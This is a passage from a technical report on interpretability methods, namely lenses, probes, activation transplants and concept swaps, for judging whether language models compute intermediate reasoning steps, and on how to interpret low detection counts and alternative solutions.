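When the judge got a list from a different problem, it never recovered both addends in the top two, so its guesses depend on the activations. The last row only partly supports Brauer and colleagues' other conclusion, that the judge selects numbers already in the list instead of inventing them. In 39 percent of DeepSeek V3's problems, the judge named both addends after the researchers had removed them, presumably by recalling atomic numbers from the names of elements in the list. This is another case of a readout supplying the step, so 35 percent is a safer encoding count than 82 percent. The equations had no such names, and the judge found the middle variable about as often as the direct search did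 (82.6 against 82.1 percent).

### Moving filler from one problem to another

At each layer, a model stores keys and values for every position, and later positions read these through attention. To test whether the answer depended on the filler, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the filler positions with those from a donor problem.

The test on one-fact addition used 500 pairs of problems with the same given number but different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13 percent of all cases, and in 22 percent of those where it had originally solved only the donor problem. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed 35 percent of the model's answers but turned only 6 percent into the donor's.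 Most of the changes disrupted the original answer without producing the donor's.

Two-fact addition allowed a finer test, because the lens had found the addends at different positions. The researchers used 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions, and pairs of problems that differed in one addend. They transplanted either the whole filler, only the positions where that addend was readable in more than 15 percent of examples, or only the others:

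| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Ranks gained by the donor's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Transplanting only the 12 positions for the first addend recovered 93 percent of the effect on the donor's rank. If the transplants had only disrupted the model, the other 41 positions should have mattered at least as much. The lens evidently picked out the positions that affect the answer, which a count alone could not have shown.

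Full swaps were rare, and the reason is unclear. In one-fact addition, the model kept its own answer or gave a third answer in 87 percent of cases. It could answer 54 percent of these questions without filler, so it may have partly recomputed the answer from the question, which was still accessible from the answer position. Alternatively, the mixture of two problems may have disrupted the later layers. The change in rank can't distinguish between these explanations, because a token at rank 11 may still have a tiny probability. Repeating the transplant with the question's numbers averaged out, as in the CODI experiment, would help distinguish them.

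It is also uncertain whether the filler carried the addend or the finished sum. The two problems in each pair shared the other addend, so the predicted answer was always the donor's own answer, and transplanting either one would have had the same effect. The sum appeared mostly at the end of the filler, so the result for the 12 positions makes the sum a less likely explanation, but those positions could hold traces of it too. Donors that differed in both addends would separate the two possibilities, as the problem with a total of 50 does for Carmen.

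### Swapping one concept for another

A transplant moves everything that an activation holds. The Jacobian lens permits a narrower change, because it assigns each token a direction in the activation. To swap "spider" for "ant", *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts the two directions into a matrix V and measures how much of each the activation h contains. Exchanging the two amounts gives a new activation:

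c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation does not change.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from spider to ant, it answered 6, although neither animal was in the prompt. Across 50 such two-step questions, with the new concept chosen at random from the same category, the answer matching the new concept became the model's first choice 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than in the filler transplants, but the questions were different and the swap covered every position, which left fewer intact copies of the original concept.

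The direction for "ant" might have contained a little of the answer 6. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The swaps also show when a readable concept has no effect. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often across four kinds of task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Counting how often "Spanish" appeared would therefore not show which tasks the swap affected.

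The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in questions that asked for different facts about them. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials; swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model computes with small numbers elsewhere, or it stores them in directions that the lens doesn't match well. A failed swap of 30 for 36 would therefore be weaker evidence than a failed swap of Spanish for French.

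### When either of two routes is enough

If the 30 is stored in two places, replacing it in one may not change the answer. In Carmen's problem, 30 appeared at several of Coconut's latent vectors, and the model may also have computed it while reading the question. The same problem arises when the model can also reach the answer by a shortcut, like the direct association between Dallas and Austin.

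Zhao, Sun and colleagues address this problem for written reasoning, where a later step may check a result that earlier steps have already established. They distinguish "and" steps, which the answer needs together with the earlier ones, from "or" steps, where either is enough. Changing an "or" step alone has little effect. They therefore alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps corrupted, and average the two effects on the model's confidence in its answer:

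score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps corrupted|)

Even on this more generous measure, most written steps had little influence. Only 6.4 percent of a Qwen-2.5 model's steps on AIME competition problems scored above 0.3. The second half of the test closely resembles the CODI experiment, where the values had to come from the latent vectors because they were no longer available from the question.

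### When a swap creates the effect

Narrow swaps can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The first holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a connection but is always zero. The third copies the input to the output and does all the work:

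h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Suppose the input is 3, and a researcher patches in the value from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This adds 1 to each. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as predicted, although neither unit affects the output in normal use. The patch used the difference in h₁ between the two runs to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

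To detect this, the researcher can remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the patch. Here that leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. Checking whether the remaining part varies between ordinary inputs also helps.

Methods that learn which direction to swap are especially prone to this kind of error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that such swaps often change the output more than replacing the entire activation does. In one example, swapping a single learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the whole activation. They prove that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must contribute about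 −2. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole input, rather than to produce the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. If only the learned swap produces the predicted answer, the researcher may have found a way to steer the model rather than a step in its normal computation. The researcher still needs to choose a good donor problem, because the whole activation may carry the answer along with the intermediate value.

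### What each result supports

If swapping 30 for 36 produces 76 more often than random vectors or unrelated donors do, the model can use the value at that place to reach the answer. This is much stronger evidence for stepwise computation than finding 30 in the activations, but it supports only the step from 30 to the total. A model that reached 30 by adding 10 three times would respond to the swap the same way as one that multiplied 10 by 3. To test the earlier step, the researcher would have to change the 10 or the 3 inside the model and see whether the 30 changes as predicted. Predicted answers in 13 percent of problems also don't establish how the model solved the others.

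If changing an activation breaks the answer, the model depends on something in that activation, but not necessarily on the intermediate value. If the answer stays the same, the model could do without the original activation, given everything else it could read. An unchanged answer is good evidence that the model doesn't use the value only if the researcher has also replaced the other copies of the value, blocked the route through the question, and shown that the same swap works where the model does need the value. The Spanish passages meet the last condition, because the swap that didn't change the continuation did change the author the model named.

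## Reading a low count: would the steps have been found if they were there?

When a search finds neither 30 nor 40 in Carmen's problem, a common reply is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is true only of a search that finds computed values no more often than others. With any better search, a miss is some evidence that the model didn't compute the step. How strong it is depends on the detection rate d and the chance rate q. If p is the probability, before the search, that the model computed the step, then after a miss

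P(computed | not found) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The table starts from a p of 50 percent:

| Detection rate | Chance rate | Probability after a miss | Probability after a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| 60% | 5% | 30% | 92% |
| 30% | 5% | 42% | 86% |
| 95% | 60% | 11% | 61% |

At a detection rate of 90 percent, a miss lowers the probability from 50 to about 10 percent. At a detection rate of 30 percent, a miss lowers it only to about 42 percent, so the researcher learns very little. Finding the step with the same poor readout would have raised the probability to 86 percent, so a readout can be good enough to support a high count but nearly useless for interpreting a low one.

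The last row describes a very wide search, such as one over every layer and position, which finds most values the model computed but also many it didn't. Finding a step this way is therefore weak evidence that it is present. Failing to find one is about as informative as in the first row, so a wide search is still a reasonable way to show that a step is missing, as long as it wouldn't find nearly everything by chance.

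A solution with many intermediate values offers more evidence if the readout's misses are independent. At a detection rate of 30 percent, ten independent misses would lower the probability that the model computed the steps from 50 to about 5 percent. But misses are rarely independent. If the model stores its numbers in a form that the readout can't detect, all the misses have the same cause. In the extreme case, where the readout finds either all the steps or none, ten misses provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 42 percent.

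Jacobian lens swaps can fail for a whole category of words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, which had also matched the lens's directions worst before any swap. Running such a lens on a thousand more arithmetic problems would add misses but hardly any evidence about whether the steps were present, so it would be more informative to try a different readout.

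### Why a readout misses a computed step

The simplest reason to miss a step that is present is that its value takes more than one token. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so when the intermediate value was "photosynthesis", the closest it came was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on 126 questions whose intermediate values took one to four tokens. It did well on single-token values, but its success fell sharply as the values got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. If Carmen solves 23 crosswords at 17 minutes each, the product is 391, which is three tokens in a model that reads numbers digit by digit, so the lens could miss it.

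Their remedy, the template lens, gives each whole word its own direction. To find it, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at those points, and subtracted what the passages for all words had in common. They also corrected for the way activations usually vary. The lens worked about equally well on words of any length. It needs a list of words in advance, and the values in a reference solution can serve as that list.

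A value may also appear in an unexpected form. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed the words "nine" and then "seven". When it was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" next to the Chinese answer. A search that accepts digits, words and translations will miss fewer values, but each extra form also raises the rate of chance matches, so the baselines have to accept the same forms.

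A search in the wrong place also misses values. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the 21 reached the top of the list about 71 percent of the way through the network, the 42 about 8 percentage points later, and the final 49 only in the last layers. Patching activations confirmed that the values mattered at these depths. A researcher who looked only at the top entry of one layer would have found at most one value.

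The position matters as much as the layer. In another test, the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence with the words "crookedly on". The fruits appeared at a piece of "crookedly" and the result of the calculation at "on". Content like the fruits appeared at the same position as a calculated result only 9 percent of the time, against 29 percent in a shuffled comparison.

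In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens lists mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them. To investigate without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through, they jumped to one country or the other. The lens starts to give sensible lists at about the same depth. This suggests that something in the model changes there, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into words.

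### Looking for the right value in the wrong form

A probe can fail because the model represents the problem in different terms from the researcher's. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello to see whether it would keep track of the board. According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), only nonlinear probes could recover whether each square was black, white or empty. In 2023 a second team instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes were 62 to 75 percent accurate for black against white and 99 percent accurate for "mine" against "yours".

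The results differ because a linear probe can't multiply two values it reads. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when m × t = 1, so a linear probe can read both m and t and still can't recover the colour, although the activations contain everything it needs. The second team also changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, and the moves the model predicted then fitted the altered board, which shows that it was using a representation of the board that the first linear probes didn't test for.

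Numbers can cause a similar problem. Studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that some language models represent days and months as points on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. If a model stores the last digit of a value as one of ten points around a circle, a linear regression that predicts the digit from this circle explains only 63 percent of its variance, because 9 and 0 are neighbours. A linear classifier with a separate score for each digit identifies every digit correctly. Using only the regression could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that the model stored the digit incompletely, even though all the information is there.

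The tuned lens fails for a different reason. It works like the logit lens but first applies a correction at each layer, trained to make the result match the model's final prediction. This training favors showing the answer early. On a question with Mars as its intermediate value and red as its answer, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens put "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its lists. A researcher who counted only top entries would wrongly conclude from the tuned lens that the model went straight to the answer.

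### Values that the model fetches or keeps elsewhere

A model doesn't have to carry a value to the position a researcher is examining, because attention can fetch it when needed if an earlier layer has computed it. In Carmen's problem, the 30 could stay at the word "crosswords" until the model computes the final sum. The Jacobian lens shows only a few things at once. While Claude read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer.

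The lenses also cover only a small part of an activation. The vocabulary directions active at any one time account for at most 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, so the rest could encode many values that no list would contain.

However, that small part matters more than its size suggests. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate value without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few vocabulary directions could express and a remainder. The vocabulary part made up 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it for the vocabulary part of another concept produced the predicted answer 61 percent of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the vocabulary part fixed, the rate fell to 6 percent. On questions like these, the lens probably misses a much smaller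 share of the reasoning than of the activation.

### Using a property without naming it

On other tasks the lens misses information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after each of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which depends on some property of the text, such as its tense, but doesn't require naming it. The other asked it to name the property. They counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the lens's ten highest entries.

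In the first passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the text, the model gave "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the lists. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related entries appeared at three positions in the same passage. The second passage called for a past-tense verb. "Past" never appeared when the model had to continue the text, but it did appear when the model was asked for the time of the events.

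Four more passages tested spelling (British or American), formality, number (singular or plural), and tone. The name of the property appeared at several positions when the model had to name it, but at few or no positions when the model only had to continue the passage. Its continuations still fitted the property every time; for example, it continued the British text with "colour".

We can't tell from six chosen passages how often this happens, but a separate test supports the result. The researchers built a probe for tense and removed the part of it that vocabulary directions could express. Real past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the ranking but the probe's reading hardly changed. A word's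 rank in the lens therefore doesn't reliably show whether the property it names is present.

A grammatical label isn't quite like an intermediate value, since a model can use the past tense without ever needing the word "past". A test with numbers comes closer to arithmetic. The model read text broken into lines of equal width and had to do one of three things:

| Task | Model's answer | Number entries in the lens | Answer after swapping the forties for the sixties |
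|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | A line break in about the right place | None | No change |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | At 20 positions | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | At more than 20 positions | S |

Results for eleven passages followed the same pattern. The model must track the length of its lines in some form to break them correctly, but an encoding count would be zero.

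Gurnee and colleagues describe line breaking as automatic and think that the lens mainly shows values that a model needs for flexible reasoning. The arithmetic example with 21 and 42 fits that view. But nobody can yet predict which tasks a model will handle automatically, and multiplying 3 by 10 may well be one of them. Asking the model for the product wouldn't show whether it is, because the question itself could make 30 appear in the lens output.

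### Proof and evidence

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a limit that applies to any readout. Let φ(s) be the model's internal state for an input s, and let r be the readout. If

r(φ(s₁)) ≠ r(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂)

because a readout gives only one output for each state. The reverse doesn't follow if the readout merges states, meaning that it gives the same output for two different states that the model can produce. For example, suppose the model holds 30 for one version of Carmen's question and 36 for another, but each number is only 400th in the lens's ranking. If the first ten entries are the same for both versions, the top-ten list merges the two states. The identical lists then don't prove that the model treats the two versions alike.

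Every readout in this report can give the same output for different activations, since ten tokens can't preserve a vector of several thousand numbers. So a count of zero never proves that the steps are absent. But researchers seldom need proof, and a readout that loses this much information can still find 90 percent of computed values, which would make a miss good evidence of absence. Keeping all the information isn't enough to make a readout useful, because the raw activation does that and nobody can see a value such as 30 by looking at it.

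Yetman is more optimistic about negative results. Yetman argues that if researchers try many kinds of probe and all of them fail, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. One probe's failure is poor evidence of absence, because the model may be able to use information that a small probe can't extract.

The two positions are compatible, and another of Mahran's results helps to show when Yetman's applies. Adding an observer to a group lets the group distinguish more inputs only if the new one separates a pair that all the others confuse. Suppose that three readouts each find 60 percent of computed values, with a chance rate of 5 percent. If their misses are independent, three failures lower the probability that a value was computed from 50 to 7 percent. If all three miss the same values, the probability falls only to 30 percent, the same as after one failure.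 Linear black-or-white probes on every layer of Othello-GPT would have been close to the second case.

Powerful probes are useful for interpreting a low count, although their successes prove little. When a probe that can multiply fails to find a product, the activation probably doesn't contain even the numbers to be multiplied.

Yetman adds that when all the probes fail, the model is likely relying on something like a look-up table. This claim goes beyond the evidence, since the model may have reached the answer by steps that nobody looked for.

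In one automated audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to a message in English, and an AI agent had to check whether the model took the writer for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. The agent could see 25 Jacobian lens entries from a single layer at each position it chose. It found no Russian words at the early positions and answered no. The agent may have been right, since the claim it was checking came from verbalizers, which are also noisy. But searching one layer of one readout was not enough to justify a flat denial.

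### From weak decoding to no reasoning

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (November 2024), Yu drew a similar conclusion about arithmetic. Yu prompted a language model to answer multi-step problems without writing out the steps, and trained probes to recover the result of each step from its hidden states. Yu found little sign of the intermediate results, and concluded that models prompted in this way hardly think about intermediate steps and may rely on experience instead of strict step-by-step reasoning.

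The strength of that inference depends on how often the probes would have found the steps if the model had computed them. The inference would be reasonable if that rate were 90 percent, but the results would hardly support it if the rate were 30 percent. A revised version of the study reports that models trained to reason silently do hold the intermediate results, so probing can find such steps in some models. But training may make a model store its steps more clearly, so the detection rate for a prompted model could be much lower.

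A stronger test would have measured the detection rate on the same prompted model, in runs where it was known to have the values. It would have probed positions in the question as well as the end of the prompt, using probes that allow for different ways of storing a number. If these probes still didn't find the steps, swapping activations between problems could have shown whether the answer depended on anything like them. The claim about experience needs separate evidence, such as a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar numbers. Yu found that changing a problem's format affected silent reasoning, which is consistent with reliance on familiar patterns but also with a fragile stepwise method.

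Later results count against the conclusion as a general claim about prompted models. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations of Brauer and colleagues without filler or written working, the logit lens showed the earlier quantities in the chain at earlier layers and the answer at later ones, all at the position that produces the answer. Opus 4.5's 21 and 42 are a second example. Both results show that prompted models can produce intermediate values in order, though they don't show what Yu's model did.

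### Measuring the detection rate

A positive control is a test on cases where the researcher already knows the value is there. The most direct kind uses the same model and the same problems, but lets the model write out its steps. Brauer and colleagues compared versions of their equation task with no filler, 25 dots, and written reasoning, using 500 problems in each. In the written version, each intermediate value appeared in the logit lens just before the model wrote it. The lens can therefore detect these values in this model, which rules out some causes of misses, such as an awkward spelling.

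The control is too easy, though, because a model's last layers have to favour 30 just before it writes 30. Finding 30 there is as weak a piece of evidence as finding the final answer. A fairer control would leave out those layers, or look for 30 later, when the model uses it in the final sum. Even then, the model can read 30 from its own text, so the detection rate may be higher than in silent runs.

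Another kind of control uses silent problems that the model almost certainly solves using a known intermediate value. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such problems, including two-step questions, arithmetic and rhymes. The intermediate value was always a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the model's next word. The Jacobian lens found more of these values than the logit lens in all six sets. The difference was small for two-step questions but large for problems that depend on the order of operations. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two of the sets, so a count of zero from a tuned lens would be much weaker evidence that the steps are absent than a count of zero from a Jacobian lens.

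The share of values found in such a test isn't yet the detection rate, because the model may not compute the expected value every time. If it does so in a share c of the problems, the share found is

f = cd + (1 − c)q

If a search finds 60 percent of the values, the model computes them in 80 percent of problems, and the chance rate is 5 percent, then d is about 74 percent. The researcher can estimate c by choosing problems where swapping the value changes the answer as predicted. This method also has a drawback, because swaps work best on values that the lens reads well.

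The control problems also need to resemble the real ones, because the detection rate varies with the model, the task and the difficulty. Brauer and colleagues' search, without its language-model judge, had the right values among its two highest entries in 35 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. When Claude worked out a sum while copying text, the result was among the five highest lens entries in 95 percent of trials, but this fell to 72 percent when Claude also had to think about an unrelated subject. Some of the drop may come from failed arithmetic rather than missed readings, but a rate measured on easy problems is probably too high for hard ones.

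In every arithmetic problem, the question's own numbers can serve as a control, because a model has to use them to solve it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's strict search, which required those numbers to appear in the latent vectors, usually failed for three of their four models even when the answer was correct. If a search of the latent vectors can miss the 10 and the 3 in Carmen's problem, it can also miss a 30 that the model calculated while reading.

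## Allowing for other valid solutions

A readout that detects every value a model computes can still score zero, because the researcher counts only the values in the reference solution. Suppose a problem comes down to 12 × 15 − 12 × 5. The reference solution is 12 × 15 = 180, 12 × 5 = 60 and 180 − 60 = 120, so its intermediate values are 180 and 60. A model that factors out the 12 computes 15 − 5 = 10 and then 12 × 10 = 120. It reasons in steps and gets the right answer but scores 0 of 2.

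With a perfect readout, this zero shows that the model didn't follow the reference solution. It doesn't help distinguish the shorter solution from a guess, because 180 and 60 are absent in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### How solutions differ

Taking out the common factor is only one way to depart from the reference:

| Difference from the reference | What the model computes | Count | What the scoring rule needs |
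|---|---|---|---|
| Another order | 12 × 5 = 60, 12 × 15 = 180, 180 − 60 = 120 | 2 of 2 | No fixed order for independent steps |
| Merged steps | 12 × 5 = 60, 12 × 15 − 60 = 120 | 1 of 2 | A reference with the merged step |
| A split step | 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 5 = 60, 120 + 60 = 180, 180 − 60 = 120 | 2 of 2 | Room for extra values |
| Another decomposition | 15 − 5 = 10, 12 × 10 = 120 | 0 of 2 | A reference with this decomposition |

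A plain count ignores order, so it accepts the first solution in the table, but it would also accept values that appear too late to be useful. A rule that requires the values to appear in the same sequence as in the reference is too strict, because it rejects a model that computes 60 before 180. A dependency graph avoids both problems. It has an arrow from each number to the result it helps produce, and the rule requires only that numbers appear before the results that depend on them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe built their backward search on such graphs, which also allow the extra values that appear when a step is split.

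Merged steps are harder to allow for. It is safer to write the merged solution as a separate reference, score each reference on its own, and keep the best score. The rule could instead skip a missing value whenever the numbers that go into it are present, but if it did this for every step, it would accept the question's numbers followed by the answer, and a guess would pass. Pooling all the references' values would also be a mistake, because a model could then score by showing the 180 of one solution and the 10 of another.

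Coconut on GPT-2 Small probably merged two steps in one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems. Rani has 10 more crabs than Monic, who has 4 fewer than Bo, who has 40. How many do they have together? The reference solution is 40 − 4 = 36, 36 + 40 = 76, 36 + 10 = 46, 76 + 46 = 122. The model answered 122, and its latent vectors showed 36 and then 46, but the search didn't find 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the model added 36, 40 and 46 in one step. They reached this explanation after seeing the vectors, so it's also possible that the search missed a 76 that was there. A merged step is plausible, however, because training replaced each written step with two latent vectors, up to a total of six. The model therefore had only three pairs of vectors for a four-step solution.

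Merging could also explain why the search does worse on long solutions. For Coconut's correct answers, the search's success rate falls from 99 percent on two-step problems to 38 percent on five-step ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the model's limited capacity to maintain long solutions. But the model answered these problems correctly, so it may have maintained a shorter solution.

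### Sets of reference solutions

The additional solutions in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search come from MultiChain GSM8k-Aug, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*. To make this set, they gave GPT-5 each problem with its reference solution and asked for other valid solutions with the same number of steps. They then removed faulty solutions by hand and dropped any that were too similar to one they already had, measured by how many characters differed. Of the 1,319 test problems, 1,310 ended up with more than one solution.

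In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. GPT-5 proposed five others:

| Proposed solution | Intermediate value | Result of the similarity check |
|---|---|---|
| 16 − (3 + 4) = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 | Dropped |
| 3 + 4 = 7, (16 − 7) × 2 = 18 | 7 | Kept |
| 16 − 3 = 13, (13 − 4) × 2 = 18 | 13 | Kept |
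| 16 − 4 = 12, (12 − 3) × 2 = 18 | 12 | Dropped |
| 2 × 16 = 32, 32 − 2 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 18 | 32 | Kept |

Dropping the first proposal doesn't harm an encoding count, because the reference already contains 9. Dropping the fourth does harm the count, because a model that subtracts the 4 eggs first computes 12, which is in none of the remaining solutions. Comparing the solutions' intermediate values would be better for counting steps than comparing their text.

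Requiring the same number of steps as the reference excludes every solution that merges or splits its steps, including the one for Rani's crabs. It would also exclude 15 − 5 = 10, 12 × 10 = 120, which has two steps instead of three. The set also can't contain the mistaken solution behind a wrong answer, because every solution in it is correct. Dilgren and Wiegreffe consider it impractical, and often impossible, to list all valid solutions.

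Each added reference also gives the search another chance to succeed by luck. If an unrelated solution passes with probability q, and K solutions pass independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)^K

With q at 5 percent, the chance of at least one lucky match is 23 percent for five references and 64 percent for twenty. A match then favours real encoding over luck by at most 4.4 to 1 with five references and 1.6 to 1 with twenty, compared with 20 to 1 for a single reference. For the smallest Coconut model, the additional solutions raised the success rate from 54 to 65 percent, which was useful only because the chance rate stayed low.

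The random baseline therefore needs as many solutions as the real search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used five random solutions for every problem, but the problems had between one and ten known solutions, so the baseline was too lenient for some and too strict for others. Their random solutions could also come from several different problems, while the known solutions to a single problem share many numbers and so give fewer separate chances of a match. A closer comparison would use all the solutions to one other problem with the same number of solutions and steps. Researchers should also decide which solutions count as valid before they look at the activations, because with enough ingenuity they could write a solution to fit almost any list of numbers.

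Hou and colleagues left out problems with several possible solutions. This avoids the need for a set of valid solutions, but the results then apply only to the remaining problems.

### One solution or several at once

Deng and colleagues made their set to test whether latent vectors can reflect several solutions to a problem at once. They trained a latent reasoning model, Latent-SFT, from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each latent step, the model feeds back an average of the vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by probability. They trained each latent step to stand for two or four tokens of a written solution, depending on the version.

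To measure how many solutions the latent steps reflect, Deng and colleagues line up each candidate solution with the latent steps, at two or four tokens per step. The mass of solution m at step t is the total probability that the model gives to the solution's tokens there, counting only tokens among the model's 100 most probable. They then compute

score_m = average over t of log(mass_{m,t} + ε)

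P_m = exp(score_m) ÷ Σ_j exp(score_j)

N_eff = exp(−Σ_m P_m log P_m)

where ε is a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. N_eff is the effective number of solutions. It is 1 if all the weight is on one solution and 5 if five solutions share it equally. Deng and colleagues treat values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning. They describe this threshold as a split of about 70 to 30 between two solutions, though by their formula it is nearer 78 to 22. Most problems exceeded it, and the average was about three to four solutions. They conclude that latent reasoning superposes several chains of reasoning.

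The measure doesn't support that conclusion well, because it only compares the solutions with one another. If the model gave no probability to the tokens of any of five solutions, all five would have the same score, log ε, and N_eff would be 5. A high N_eff can therefore mean that the model follows several of the solutions or none of them.

Averaging over the steps also hides strong preferences. Suppose one solution has a mass of 0.5 at each of six steps and another has 0.25. The formula gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so N_eff is 1.9, which counts as parallel reasoning. Adding the logarithms instead of averaging them would make the ratio of the weights 64 to 1 and N_eff about 1.1.

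Solutions to the same problem also share many tokens, such as the 16 and 18 in every solution to Janet's problem. Deng and colleagues chose their threshold partly to allow for solutions that begin alike, but two solutions with the same tokens would still score 2. A better test would use only the values that distinguish the solutions, such as 7, 13 and 32, and run the same calculation on solutions to a different problem as a baseline.

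Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found no sign of parallel reasoning with Soft Thinking, a method that feeds similar averages to an ordinary language model without special training. When they replaced an averaged vector with the vector of its most probable token in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the activations hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction). They conclude that the model settles on one token within its first few layers. But the averages contained few alternatives. Their mean entropy was 0.18 nats, which corresponds to about 1.2 equally likely tokens, and where the model was less certain, it was mostly choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model like Latent-SFT, which is trained to produce such averages.

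### Different solutions for different problems

A model may also follow one solution on some problems and a different one on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. To solve 3 + 5 + 2, the model could first compute 8, 7 or 5, depending on which two numbers it adds first. For each pair, they trained an intervention that swaps part of the activations, and measured how often the model then gave the answer expected if it adds that pair first.

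Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had the total. Between those layers, adding the first two numbers first gave the best predictions. This makes sense because the model has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But none of the three orders predicted all the answers.

Pîslar and colleagues then allowed different hypotheses for different problems. A program assigned problems to a hypothesis as long as a chosen share of the swaps among those problems gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. When the required share was 90 percent or more, combinations of hypotheses covered more of the 1,000 addition problems than single hypotheses did.

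They ran the same test on 64 logical expressions, such as not (not X and Y). A model can evaluate the part in brackets first, or it can use De Morgan's laws to turn the expression into X or not Y. When every swap had to succeed, no single hypothesis covered more than about half of the expressions, while the best combination covered 88 percent. Some of this gain may come from selection, because the program formed the groups based on which swaps had worked. It would be more convincing to predict from the question alone which solution the model will use, and then check the prediction on new problems.

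Swaps can also confirm more than one solution to the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two incompatible algorithms for this, and both passed every swap, each at several places in the network. This happened partly because the researchers could try every way of matching units to the algorithms' intermediate values. Someone who looks for a particular number with a fixed readout has much less freedom. But if one solution passes a swap test, an untested one might also have passed, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

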